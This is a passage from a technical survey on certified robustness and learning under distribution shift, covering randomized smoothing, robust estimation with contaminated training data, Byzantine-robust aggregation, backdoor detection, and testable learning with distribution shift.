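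The bound is correct if every input keeps its label as it moves, as adversarial training assumes. Otherwise, the label probabilities must also change slowly as the input moves. With two classes and a loss between 0 and 1, if these probabilities change at a rate of at most K, adding K to the network's Lipschitz constant makes the bound correct. Nobody can confirm such a K from unlabelled test data.

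### Certifying a majority vote

Randomized smoothing doesn't constrain the network at all. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any base classifier into a smoothed one, which returns the class that the base classifier is most likely to choose after Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to the input. Certifying an image takes these steps:

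1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, such as 100, to guess the winning class.
2. Classify n fresh copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound p on the probability that a noisy copy gets this class.
4. If p is above 1/2, return the class with a certified radius of σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5, 1.28 for p = 0.9 and 2.33 for p = 0.99. With σ = 0.5, the last two values give radii of 0.64 and 1.16.

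The formula comes from the worst case for the defender. We know that the base classifier gives the winning class to a share p of the noisy copies of x, but not which copies. An attacker who moves x by δ moves the whole cloud of copies by δ. The worst arrangement is a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with the winning class on the side the cloud is leaving. The boundary starts Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the cloud's center, and the move brings it closer by ‖δ‖/σ. The class keeps its majority until the center reaches the boundary, when ‖δ‖ = σΦ⁻¹(p). A base classifier with exactly this boundary could exist, so no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about the classifier.

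Randomized smoothing also gives a Lipschitz certificate. Cohen and colleagues note that Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the input, always has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. The noise guarantees this bound for any base classifier, however large or irregular, whereas LipNeXt has to build its bound into its weights.

This freedom improves accuracy. On a sample of 500 ImageNet images, a smoothed ResNet-50 from 2019 reached 37% certified accuracy at radius 1 and 57% clean accuracy. Seven years later, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt reaches 22.4% certified accuracy at the same radius and 41.0% clean accuracy. LipNeXt's certificate, however, takes only one pass and cannot fail because of unlucky sampling.

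### The price of confidence

Suppose all n noisy copies get the same class. The true probability could still be slightly below 1. If it were below 0.001^(1/n), n unanimous votes would have had a chance of less than 0.001, so with a failure probability of 0.001 the best lower bound is

$$p\ =\ 0.001^{1/n}$$

For 1,000 samples, p is about 0.9931 and the largest possible radius is 2.46σ. The largest radius rises to 3.20σ for 10,000 samples and 3.81σ for 100,000. Using 100 times as many samples therefore extends the radius by only 55%, even in this most favorable case.

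Certifying large radii therefore requires a larger σ, and more noise hides more of the image. The best ImageNet model for radius 0.5 used σ = 0.25 and had a clean accuracy of 67%. The best for radius 3 used σ = 1, had a clean accuracy of 44%, and certified 12% of images at that radius.

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet image on one graphics card, using 100,000 samples per image. At that rate, all 50,000 validation images would have taken about 64 days. Predicting without a certificate took 0.15 seconds per image with 100 samples, though the classifier abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can also cause abstentions by moving an image to just inside its certified radius, where the vote is almost tied.

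Hu and colleagues argue that even a failure probability of 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses. This objection seems weaker than the one about computing time, because lowering the probability to one in a million reduces the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

### Removing the noise first

Networks trained on clean images do badly on noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs with noise. Denoised smoothing lets an ordinary classifier be used without this training, by running each noisy copy through a denoiser first. The certificate stays valid because it holds for any base classifier, including a denoiser followed by a classifier. The best denoisers are diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise gradually. Carlini and colleagues run such a model for a single step, at the stage where its noise level matches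 σ.

With a 552-million-parameter denoiser, a 305-million-parameter classifier and σ = 0.5, this method has a clean accuracy of 74.4% on ImageNet and a certified accuracy of 64.4% at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at radius 1 (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025, *Dual Randomized Smoothing*). Neither network had any special training, yet the result at radius 1 is 15 percentage points above that of 2019.

When the denoiser misestimates the noise, it causes a distribution shift of its own, because the cleaned image differs from anything in the classifier's training data. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) use a gradient step, as in adversarial training, to find noise whose cleaned images most mislead the classifier, then fine-tune the classifier on those images. Certified accuracy at radius 1 was 64%, compared with 59% after fine-tuning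 on random noise. They tested only 100 ImageNet images, which gives a standard error of about 5 points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Sun and colleagues instead let σ vary from image to image. But the theorem assumes a fixed σ, and an attacker might change the image so that the system picks a different one. They therefore choose σ with a second smoothed classifier and certify that choice too. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two failure probabilities add up to the stated 0.001. Each CIFAR-10 image took 22.58 seconds with 10,000 samples, compared with 14.07 seconds for denoised smoothing with a fixed σ.

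On ImageNet, the dual method beat an earlier method with variable noise at radii from 0.5 to 1.5. But plain denoised smoothing with σ = 0.5 did better at all those radii, certifying 52.4% against 48.0% at radius 1. With 10,000 samples, σ = 0.5 can't certify a radius above 1.6. At radius 2, the dual method certified 17.0%, but a fixed σ of 1 certified 24.0%. So the dual method is more useful to someone who needs one system for many radii than to someone who knows the radius in advance.

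Shpilevskiy and colleagues denoise in 20 steps and use the input again in the early steps. Each use gives an attacker some influence, so the method tracks the total and stops using the input when the total equals the influence of a single use with noise σ. The usual certificate therefore still holds. On 250 ImageNet images, the method raised the share classified correctly with a positive certified radius from 26.8% to 32.0% at σ = 2, but lowered it slightly at σ = 1. The extra steps make the method slower.

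### Faster certificates, and weaker ones

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) compared the speed of several methods on the same type of processor. The first four rows below come from its ImageNet comparison, with σ = 0.5. The other rows come from the studies just described, which give no times for ImageNet.

| Method | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1 | Seconds per image | Does the certificate hold? |
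|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with noise training | 45.4% | 34.6% | 123.5 | With high probability |
| The same with early stopping | 45.6% | 34.2% | 24.9 | With high probability |
| Accelerated Smoothing | 48.1% | 34.8% | 6.2 | No formal guarantee |
| Laplace-bridged smoothing | 58.2% | 46.5% | 10.8 | Only for an approximation |
| Denoised smoothing | 64.4% | 52.4% | not reported | With high probability |
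| Dual smoothing | 60.6% | 48.0% | not reported | With high probability |
| Denoised, trained on misleading noise | 74% | 64% | not reported | With high probability |

The second row uses a 2024 method by Voracek, based on confidence bounds that remain valid no matter when sampling stops. It makes smoothing about five times faster with almost no loss. Accelerated Smoothing, also from 2024, trains another network to predict the vote counts. Errors in that prediction, which the method does not limit, can produce a radius that is too large.

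Laplace-bridged smoothing, the 2026 method, replaces the noisy copies with a calculation. It runs the network once, approximates it near the image with a linear function, and calculates how noise would spread the scores. It then fits a simple probability distribution to those scores and draws 100,000 samples from it, which takes far less time than running the network on noisy copies. On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 1.4 seconds instead of 691.

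Lin and colleagues describe the result as a formal guarantee, but their confidence bound covers only the samples from the fitted distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the real vote. Their theorem about this difference contains an unknown constant, which they leave out of the certified radius, and it assumes that noise barely changes the scores. The linear approximation is accurate only near the image, but noise with σ = 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 image a distance of about 28.

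The difference appears to be very large in their own table. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, counting real votes certifies the correct class for 8.4% of images at radius 0, while the reported figure for Laplace-bridged smoothing is 85.4%. The radius formula needs a lower bound on the real share of votes, which Laplace-bridged smoothing doesn't provide, so its reported radii are estimates and not certificates.

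### Norms other than Euclidean

Gaussian smoothing gives weak guarantees when every pixel can change a little. Cohen and colleagues prove that, if only the class probabilities are known, the perturbations it can certify are exactly those within the Euclidean radius R. A change of ε to each of d values has length ε√d, so the certificate covers only changes of up to R/√d per value. On ImageNet √d is about 388, so a radius of 1 covers changes of up to about 0.66/255 per value, which is less than one brightness step.

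The usual ImageNet test for adversarial training allows each pixel value to change by up to 4/255. Certifying robustness to all such changes by randomized smoothing would require an ℓ2 radius of 6.1, and therefore noise with σ of at least 1.6, even if all 100,000 votes agreed. At σ = 1.5, plain denoised smoothing already classifies only 38.4% of images correctly with a certificate of any size.

Other kinds of noise do not remove the obstacle. Suppose the noise is independent for each value, with standard deviation s. Raising all d values by ε raises their sum by dε, while noise typically changes the sum by only s√d. A base classifier that looks only at the sum will notice the attack once ε√d is well above s, so a certificate that works for every base classifier needs noise that grows with √d. Blum and colleagues proved a more general limit of this kind in 2020, for noise of any shape and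 for every ℓₚ norm with p above 2. (The Euclidean norm is ℓ₂, and the largest change to any value is ℓ∞.)

The limit is less severe when extra pixels are redundant. Enlarging an image from 56 to 224 pixels on each side replaces each pixel with 16, and averaging those 16 cuts independent noise by a factor of four. The larger image can therefore tolerate four times as much noise. This offsets the fourfold increase in √d, so the certified change per pixel stays the same.

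Even at low resolution, smoothing falls behind certified training as the allowed change per pixel grows. On CIFAR-10, a change of 2/255 per value corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 0.43. Denoised smoothing certifies 57.0% of images at radius 0.5, within ten points of the best certified training at 2/255. A change of 8/255 corresponds to a radius of 1.74. Denoised smoothing with σ = 1 certifies only 7.3% at radius 1.75, while plain interval training certifies about 35% at 8/255.

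Perturbations measured in the ℓ₁ norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, are easier to certify. This sum is never smaller than the Euclidean length, so a Gaussian certificate also covers ℓ₁ perturbations of the same size. Uniform noise is designed for the ℓ₁ norm. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, standard smoothing with uniform noise certified 48.2% of ImageNet images at an ℓ₁ radius of 1 and 30.8% at a radius of 3.

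## Learning from partly corrupted training data

The guarantees so far assume the training examples are a fair sample from some distribution. But data from the open web or from several merged medical studies may contain points that somebody planted or recorded wrongly. This is also a distribution shift, because people will use the model on clean data. For decades, every known method for handling such points in high-dimensional data either took exponential time or had an error that grew with the number of features. A 2016 algorithm called the filter avoids both problems when the clean data are well behaved.

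### Contamination and total variation distance

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, study an adversary who inspects the clean examples and replaces a fraction ε of them with anything at all. Statisticians often use a weaker model that Peter Huber proposed in 1964, in which the adversary can add points but not remove any. The training distribution is then

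$$P \;=\; (1-\varepsilon)\,Q + \varepsilon N$$

where Q is the clean distribution, on which the model will be tested, and N is arbitrary.

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is at most ε exactly when we can turn Q into P by moving at most ε of the probability. An adversary who inspects the examples is at least as powerful as one who picks any P within distance ε of Q and draws the training data from P.

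Contamination can change both inputs and labels, so it is not covariate shift. But any classifier's error rates on P and Q differ by at most ε. So if some classifier in H labels all the clean data correctly, the joint error λ is at most ε. The only assumption about labels is that ε is small, which nobody can confirm from the corrupted data alone.

Error rates are easy to protect from corrupted data because they lie between 0 and 1. Averages of unbounded quantities are harder to protect, and gradient descent computes such an average at every step.

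### Estimating a mean in 10,000 dimensions

Suppose the clean data follow a Gaussian with d features, a variance of 1 in every direction and an unknown mean. With one feature, an adversary can move the average as far as they like by planting a single value, but planting 10% of the points far to the right moves the median by only about 0.14.

With many features, we could take the median of each one separately. Each median can be off by an amount of order ε, and over d features these errors add up to a distance of order ε√d. For ε = 0.1 and d = 10,000, this distance is 10, ignoring constants. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, has an error of the same order in the worst case.

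The Tukey median is far more accurate, with an error of order ε regardless of the number of features. A point's depth is the smallest share of the data that any flat boundary through it leaves on one side, and the Tukey median is the point with the greatest depth. However, computing it is NP-hard, and the best known algorithms take time exponential in d.

### The filter

A clean point in 10,000 dimensions typically lies about 100 from the mean. An adversary can put all the planted points at that distance in a single direction. No planted point looks unusual on its own, but together they move the average by 10 and raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about 900.

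This happens whenever planted points move the average. If they lie at an average distance D from the clean mean in some direction, the overall average moves by s = εD. The separation between the two groups adds

$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)D^2 \;=\; \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,s^2}{\varepsilon}$$

to the variance in that direction. The filter looks for this extra variance:

1. Compute the average and the covariance matrix of the remaining points.
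2. Find the direction in which the points vary most, which is the covariance matrix's top eigenvector.
3. If the variance in this direction is below a threshold slightly above 1, return the average.
4. Otherwise, find a distance along this direction beyond which there are many more points than a Gaussian would produce. Remove those points and return to step 1.

Each removal discards more planted points than clean ones, so the filter stops before removing more than a fraction of order ε of the clean data. The threshold exceeds 1 by an amount of order ε log(1/ε). The surviving planted points can therefore move the average by s only if s²/ε is at most of this order, so s is at most of order ε√log(1/ε).

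| Estimator | Error, ignoring constants | For ε = 0.1 and d = 10,000 | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | unlimited | unlimited | one pass over the data |
| Median of each feature | ε√d | 10 | fast |
| Tukey median | ε | 0.1 | NP-hard |
| Filter | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.15 | polynomial time |

The Tukey median is still NP-hard to compute for arbitrary data, but the filter has to work only when the clean points come from a well-behaved distribution. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) point out in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* that on such data every accurate estimate is close to the Tukey median, so the filter in effect approximates it.

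They also show that about d/ε² samples are enough, or a million in the example, ignoring constants and logarithms. This result assumes that the covariance is known and that extreme values are as rare as in a Gaussian. If we know only that the variance is at most σ² in every direction, the error grows to order σ√ε, or about 0.32 for σ = 1. No method can improve on that by more than a constant factor without further assumptions. Estimating an unknown covariance matrix takes about d²/ε² samples, or 10 billion in the example.

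In tests with 100 to 400 features and 10% planted points, the filter was almost as accurate as the average of the clean points alone. The errors of the ordinary average and the geometric median grew with the number of features. Another test used genetic data from 1,387 Europeans, reduced to 20 features. The two main directions of variation in this data reproduce a rough map of Europe. Planted points ruined the map, and the filter mostly restored it. But the filter also removed some real people from Eastern Europe and Turkey, probably because the sample included so few (only four from Turkey). A filter can therefore remove data from the rare groups that group DRO is meant to protect.

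### What efficient algorithms still give up

The remaining gap between ε and ε√log(1/ε) seems unavoidable for fast algorithms. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, prove that an SQ algorithm with error of order ε needs time at least d raised to a power that grows as the fourth root of log(1/ε). They also give an algorithm that achieves this error with an exponent of order √log(1/ε). The proof uses a distribution that is slightly non-Gaussian in one secret direction, much like the hard classification problem of Bubeck and colleagues. In practice the gap is small, since √log(1/ε) is about 1.5 for ε = 0.1 and 2.6 for ε = 0.001.

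This lower bound depends on the adversary's power to delete points. Deleting the most extreme 10% of a Gaussian along one direction lowers the variance there from 1 to about 0.62, so the adversary can then add points that a variance test will miss. In Huber's model, where the adversary cannot delete points, a polynomial-time algorithm reaches error of order ε.

For some problems the gap is in the number of samples, and it can be much larger. Suppose only k of the d entries of the mean are nonzero. A fast algorithm needs on the order of k log d samples when the data are not contaminated. The same number is enough in principle with contamination, but the known fast algorithms need k² log d. For k = 100 and d = 100,000, that is about 115,000 samples instead of 1,200, ignoring constants. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart show that an SQ algorithm with far fewer than k² samples takes more than polynomial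 time, even in Huber's model. They prove a similar gap, between about d and d² samples, for estimating a covariance matrix to within a factor of two.

### Filtering gradients

The gradient of the training loss is the average of the examples' gradients, so a learner could run the filter at every training step. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, do it less often, because filtering takes longer than a gradient step:

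1. Train the model in the ordinary way on the remaining data.
2. Compute every example's gradient at the trained parameters, and find the direction in which these gradients vary most.
3. Remove the examples whose gradients lie furthest out in that direction, and train again.

Suppose the clean gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction at all parameter values. With enough data, Sever then finds parameters where the gradient of the clean loss has length of order σ√ε, regardless of d. If the loss is convex and the parameters lie within a region of radius r, the clean loss is within order rσ√ε of its minimum. For a neural network, the theorem guarantees only a nearly stationary point.

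The team tested Sever on spam detection with 4,137 training emails and 5,116 features. When 1% of the emails were planted, the worst of 96 attacks raised Sever's error to 7.34%, compared with 13.43 to 20.48% for the other defenses and 3% without an attack. One of those defenses removed the examples with the highest loss, which works badly because a coordinated group of planted examples can change the model so that it fits them better than the real data.

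When 3% of the training emails were planted, six of 48 attacks raised Sever's error well above 7%, in one case to 13.53%. The model classified some of the planted emails correctly, so their gradients were zero until the filter had removed others. A third round of filtering reduced the error to at most 7.4% on all six attacks. In a drug-discovery task with 3,084 training examples and 10% planted points, Sever's squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other defenses and 1.23 on clean data.

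The theorem does not explain the spam results. For this kind of classifier, it requires on the order of d/ε examples, or about 500,000 here. Its bound on the excess loss is of order ε^(1/4), which is about 0.32 for ε = 0.01.

### Classifiers with guaranteed error

If an adversary controls a fraction ε of the data, a fixed classifier cannot guarantee an error below 2ε, and a randomized one cannot guarantee an error below ε. For example, suppose a single input makes up 10% of the clean data, and two classifiers in H disagree only on that input. An adversary who controls 5% of the data can relabel half of the copies of that input, so that the data look the same whichever classifier is right. Any fixed answer is then wrong on 10% of the clean data in one of the two cases, while a coin flip is wrong on 5% on average in both.

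Empirical risk minimization (ERM) on the corrupted data achieves error at most 2ε + γ, where γ is a small margin for sampling error. The true classifier is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the corrupted data, so the classifier that ERM picks is too, and it may also be wrong on the fraction ε that the adversary removed. But ERM on corrupted data is NP-hard even for halfspaces.

If the adversary can change only labels, a well-known method avoids this problem by fitting a low-degree polynomial to the labels. For suitable input distributions, such a polynomial approximates a halfspace well on average, and finding the best fit is a convex problem. An adversary who can also change inputs can ruin the fit with one point far from the origin, where the polynomial takes very large values. Researchers therefore widely believed that the method tolerated only wrong labels.

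In *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) showed that this belief was wrong. Their filter checks the averages of low-degree polynomials, such as the variance, and removes the points that distort them. Fitting a polynomial to the remaining points gives an error of at most 2ε + γ. For a fixed γ, the running times match the best known for data where only the labels are corrupted. For instance, learning an intersection of k halfspaces under a Gaussian distribution takes time d^O(log k), with an exponent exponentially smaller than in earlier methods.

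A year later, Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*, reached ε + γ with a randomized classifier. They build on an idea of Blanc's. If a candidate classifier c in H is the true one, then a certain share of the data must be corrupted. Blanc proved that some randomized classifier disagrees with every candidate c at a rate no higher than about c's share. For the true classifier, this share is at most ε.

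Blanc's method for finding such a predictor was slow. The 2026 algorithm instead uses a game like the one in multi-distribution learning. In each round, it takes a weighted majority vote of the candidates, then shifts weight towards those that disagree with the vote more often than their implied corruption allows. The final predictor uses the vote from a randomly chosen round.

With an ERM oracle, the algorithm runs in polynomial time and, ignoring constants, needs about 3 million samples for halfspaces on d = 100 features with γ = 0.1. A second version needs no oracle, but its running time for halfspaces under a Gaussian is about d^(1/γ²), which is 100¹⁰⁰ for the same values. The result is therefore of theoretical interest but not yet practical.

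Both versions also need a sample of unlabeled clean inputs. The version without an oracle further assumes that polynomials of the clean inputs rarely take extreme values, which holds for Gaussians and many other standard distributions. Some assumption like this seems necessary, because learning halfspaces with wrong labels is probably intractable when the inputs can follow any distribution.

The 2025 paper also covers datasets in which most points are planted, as long as the adversary only adds points. If the dataset is m times as large as its clean part, the error on clean data is at most m·opt + γ, where opt is the lowest error of any classifier in H on the whole dataset. For example, if half the data are planted and the best classifier is wrong on 3% of all points, the bound is 6% + γ. No learner can guarantee less than half of m·opt.

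This requires a pair of polynomials, one above the classifier's output at every point and one below it. *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) explains that such a pair remains informative under other input distributions. However, the pair usually needs a higher degree. When half the data is planted, the running time for k halfspaces rises from d^O(log k) to d^O(k⁶). *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) applies a related filter to test points.

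### Corrupted training data and a later shift

A user may face both planted training points and a shift at test time. Protecting against both is difficult because CVaR puts its weight on the highest losses, which may belong to the planted points. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) treats the corruption as happening before training and the shift after it. The learner sees only corrupted data but aims to minimize the worst-case risk over all distributions within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the clean one.

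Their method covers linear models with parameters w, whose loss is a convex function of the score w·x and changes at a rate of at most ζ as the score changes. As a function of the input, the loss then has a Lipschitz constant of ζ‖w‖. If labels cannot change, the worst-case risk is the same Lipschitz bound as before:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\big[\ell(w;x,y)\big] + \rho\,\zeta\,\|w\|$$

The second term doesn't depend on the data, so contamination affects only the first. The algorithm alternates between updating one number per example and updating w, using a robust mean estimate for each update of w. If the clean inputs have variance at most σ² in every direction, about d/ε samples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to get within order ‖w*‖σζ√ε of the optimum, where w* is the best solution. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, and the fastest robust mean estimators need only a logarithmic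 number of passes over the data.

The guarantee is loose even at low contamination. If ‖w*‖, σ and ζ all equal 1, contamination of 1% gives an error of order 0.1, which is twice the penalty for a shift of ρ = 0.05.

### Deep networks

Modern networks often have more than 2³⁰ parameters, and the covariance matrix of their gradients would have about 10¹⁸ entries at that size. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) calls standard filters impractical in high dimensions for this reason. Simpler alternatives such as coordinatewise medians offer little protection at this scale. An attacker can bias them by an amount that grows with √d, where d is the number of parameters. For 2³⁰ parameters, √d is about 33,000, and *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (2023) calls the resulting guarantee vacuous for modern models.

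But the filter needs only the direction of greatest variance, and repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the data can approximate that direction without storing the covariance matrix. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) introduces RandEigen, a filter that finds this direction with a fast randomized procedure. For n gradients of length d, it takes time nearly proportional to nd. It stops when the variance no longer changes much, so the user doesn't need to know the variance of the clean data in advance. RandEigen was about 15 times faster than the older filter at d = 1,000 and more than 300 times faster above d = 8,000.

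Lee and colleagues tested RandEigen mainly in federated learning, where many devices send gradients to a server and an attacker controls some of the devices. It countered ten attacks on image and language models and lowered accuracy by at most 2% when there was no attack. The theory requires fewer than one in twelve gradients to be corrupt, but the method still worked when one in five was corrupt.

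Its guarantee limits the bias in each training step to a constant times the largest standard deviation of the clean gradients in any direction. This limit does not depend explicitly on d, but it can still be large when a batch has far fewer gradients than the network has parameters. For 1,000 gradients with independent entries of variance 1 and d = 2³⁰, the largest standard deviation is about 1,000. The entries of real gradients are not independent, so the true figure may be much lower. The random error of the batch average would be about as large, but random errors tend to cancel over many steps, whereas an attacker can bias every step in the same direction. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an attack might succeed through many small biases.

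Having too few samples also breaks the original filter. With 500 clean Gaussian points in 1,000 dimensions, the largest sample variance in any direction is about 5.8, although the true variance is 1 in every direction. The standard implementation uses a threshold of 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), or 1.69 for a corrupted fraction ε = 0.1, so it would start removing clean points. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, correct the threshold with a term that depends on √(d/n), where d is the dimension and n the number of samples. On Gaussian data, the corrected filters were typically about as accurate as the average of the clean points. They were also considerably more accurate than the ordinary average on embeddings, the vectors that language and image models use to represent their inputs. Embeddings are harder because they need not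 be Gaussian or vary equally in all directions.

Filtering can also use the network's internal features instead of its gradients. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) applies this to backdoors, in which an attacker adds training images with a small mark and a wrong label so that the mark later triggers that label. The method trains a network on the poisoned data, finds the direction in which its features for a class vary most, and removes the outliers along it. The same tools failed on the raw images because the mark becomes a strong signal only through training. The survey *Backdoor Learning* (2020) describes SPECTRE, a more effective successor that first robustly estimates the covariance of the clean data.

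According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), this approach works best when the clean examples of a class form a compact cluster and the poisoned ones share a distinct direction. The theorems for the filter do not guarantee either condition. They assume that the clean points come from a fixed, well-behaved distribution, but here the network that computes the features was trained partly on poisoned examples, so an attacker can also influence the features of the clean examples.

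## Testing for shift before accepting a classifier

The training methods so far return a model no matter how much the test data differ from the training data. In practice, a user can often collect unlabeled test inputs first, such as scans from the new hospital, and refuse to use a classifier if those inputs look too unfamiliar. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) made refusal part of the learning problem. In this framework, called TDS learning, the learner receives labeled training examples and unlabeled test inputs, and either rejects or returns a classifier with a guarantee on its test error.

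### Soundness and completeness

Let P and Q be the training and test distributions, and let H be a class of classifiers with joint error λ. A TDS learner with accuracy ε and failure probability δ must meet two conditions:

- Soundness: for every Q, with probability at least 1 − δ over the samples, the learner either rejects or returns a classifier h with err_Q(h) ≤ ψ(λ) + ε. Here ψ is a fixed function, such as 2λ.
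- Completeness: if the inputs have the same distribution under P and Q, the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

In the noise-free setting, one classifier in H labels both distributions perfectly, so λ is 0 and an accepted classifier has a test error of at most ε.

Because a TDS learner can reject, it needs no assumption about the test inputs. In the earlier example with all training inputs at a and all test inputs at b, a learner that cannot reject cannot guarantee an error below 1/2. A TDS learner can detect that the inputs do not overlap and reject, which satisfies soundness. Completeness rules out a learner that always rejects.

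A TDS learner still needs an assumption about the test labels, because it never sees them. Suppose Q has the same inputs as P but the opposite label on every one. The learner receives the same data as it would without any shift, so completeness requires it to accept, and a classifier that is good on P is then wrong on nearly every test input. This does not violate soundness, because λ is 1. Klivans and colleagues compare this case with the unshifted one to prove that, if H contains the opposite of each of its classifiers, no TDS learner can guarantee error much below λ.

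Soundness limits the probability that the learner accepts a bad classifier, but it doesn't limit the conditional probability that a classifier is bad given that the learner accepted it. If δ is 0.01 and some Q passes the test in only 1% of runs, all those acceptances could be mistakes. A user who keeps drawing new samples until the test passes therefore loses the guarantee. Completeness is also a weak guarantee, since it allows the learner to reject a harmless shift.

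### Comparing moments

The basic test compares moments, which are averages of products of input features. Suppose the training inputs follow a standard Gaussian with 100 features, and the true label is 1 when v·x is at least 6 and −1 otherwise, for some unknown direction v of length 1. A Gaussian input meets this condition about once in a billion draws, so a million training examples will almost certainly all have label −1 and contain almost no information about v. The obvious classifier always predicts −1, but a shifted test distribution could put every input beyond the boundary, making every prediction wrong.

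Checking moments can rule this out. Under the Gaussian, the average of (v·x)⁴ is 3. Each input beyond the boundary contributes at least 6⁴ = 1,296 to the total, so if the average is also 3 on the test inputs, at most 3/1,296 of them, or 0.23%, lie beyond it, whatever the test distribution. Since (v·x)⁴ is a weighted sum of products of four features, checking the averages of all such products covers every direction v at once. Checking only products of two features would give a limit of 1/36, or 2.8%.

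The general method uses sandwiching polynomials. For a classifier f with labels −1 and 1, these are two polynomials of degree k with

$$p_{\text{down}}(x)\ \le\ f(x)\ \le\ p_{\text{up}}(x)\ \ \text{for every } x,\qquad \mathbb{E}_P\big[(p_{\text{up}}-p_{\text{down}})^2\big]\ \le\ \varepsilon$$

In the example, p_down is the constant −1 and p_up is −1 + 2(v·x/6)⁴. If every classifier in H has such a pair, the following learner works:

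1. Average every product of up to 2k features over the test inputs, and reject if any average is noticeably different from its value under the training distribution.
2. Otherwise, fit a polynomial p of degree k to the training labels by least squares, and return the sign of p.

To see why, take the noise-free case and let f be the true classifier. Since f lies between the two polynomials, it is never further from p_down than p_up is. Therefore

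$$\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(p-f)^2\big]\ \le\ 2\,\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(p-p_{\text{down}})^2\big]+2\,\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(p_{\text{up}}-p_{\text{down}})^2\big]$$

Both terms on the right are averages of polynomials of degree 2k, so once the moments match, they are nearly the same under P as under Q. They are small under P because p and both sandwiching polynomials are close to f there. So p is also close to f on the test inputs. Wherever the sign of p is wrong, p differs from f by at least 1, so the test error is at most the left-hand side.

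The sandwiching polynomials bound f from above and below at every point, and unlabeled data are enough to measure the gap between them. A polynomial that approximates f well only on average could be far off on inputs that are rare in training but common in the test data, and matching moments would not reveal this because f itself is not a polynomial.

The number of moments grows quickly with the number of features and the degree. With 100 features, there are about 4.6 million products of up to four features, and with 1,000 there are about 42 billion. A color image of 224 × 224 pixels already has about 11 billion products of up to two features. Halfspaces under Gaussian data need a degree of about 1/ε², ignoring logarithms. For ε = 0.1 that is about 100, and 100 features have about 9 × 10⁵⁸ products of up to that degree. The guarantee is also loose when labels are noisy. Klivans and colleagues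 prove that the error is at most 32λ + ε, but for λ = 2% this bound is at least 64%.

### Testing for one classifier instead of all pairs

A learner could instead estimate the discrepancy from the classical bound, which compares how often pairs of classifiers disagree on the two sets of inputs. Rejecting when the discrepancy is large gives an error of at most 2λ + ε from a modest number of samples, but the discrepancy takes too long to compute. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues prove that for halfspaces and arbitrary sets of points, it is NP-hard even to tell a discrepancy near 1 from one near 0 (*Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, 2024).

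The proof starts from a set of labeled points, about half of them positive, and considers the discrepancy between the positive and negative points. If some halfspace fits nearly all the labels, it disagrees with a constant classifier on almost all the points with one label and almost none with the other, so the discrepancy is near 1. Conversely, a quadratic inequality describes the region where two halfspaces disagree, so a large discrepancy gives a quadratic rule that predicts the labels better than guessing. It is NP-hard to distinguish point sets that a halfspace fits almost perfectly from those on which no quadratic rule does much better than guessing.

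But a user needs a guarantee only for the classifier h that training produced. With h fixed, the relevant quantity is the localized discrepancy

$$\mathrm{disc}_h(P,Q)\ =\ \max_{f\in H}\ \Big(\Pr_Q[h\neq f]-\Pr_P[h\neq f]\Big)$$

The proof of the classical bound compares h only with the classifier that achieves λ, so err_Q(h) is at most err_P(h) + λ + disc_h(P, Q).

To test the localized discrepancy, Chandrasekaran and colleagues multiply each product of features by h's own answer, −1 or 1. The averages of these quantities are called Chow parameters. The test compares them, along with the ordinary moments, on the two sets of inputs. Two classifiers h and f disagree with probability (1 − E[hf])/2, so it is enough to show that E[hf] does not fall much on the test data. The sandwich gives

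$$\mathbb{E}_Q[hf]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_Q[h\,p_{\text{up}}]-\mathbb{E}_Q[p_{\text{up}}-p_{\text{down}}]$$

If the averages match, the right-hand side is close to its value under P, which is close to E_P[hf]. This holds for every f in H, even though the test never searches through H.

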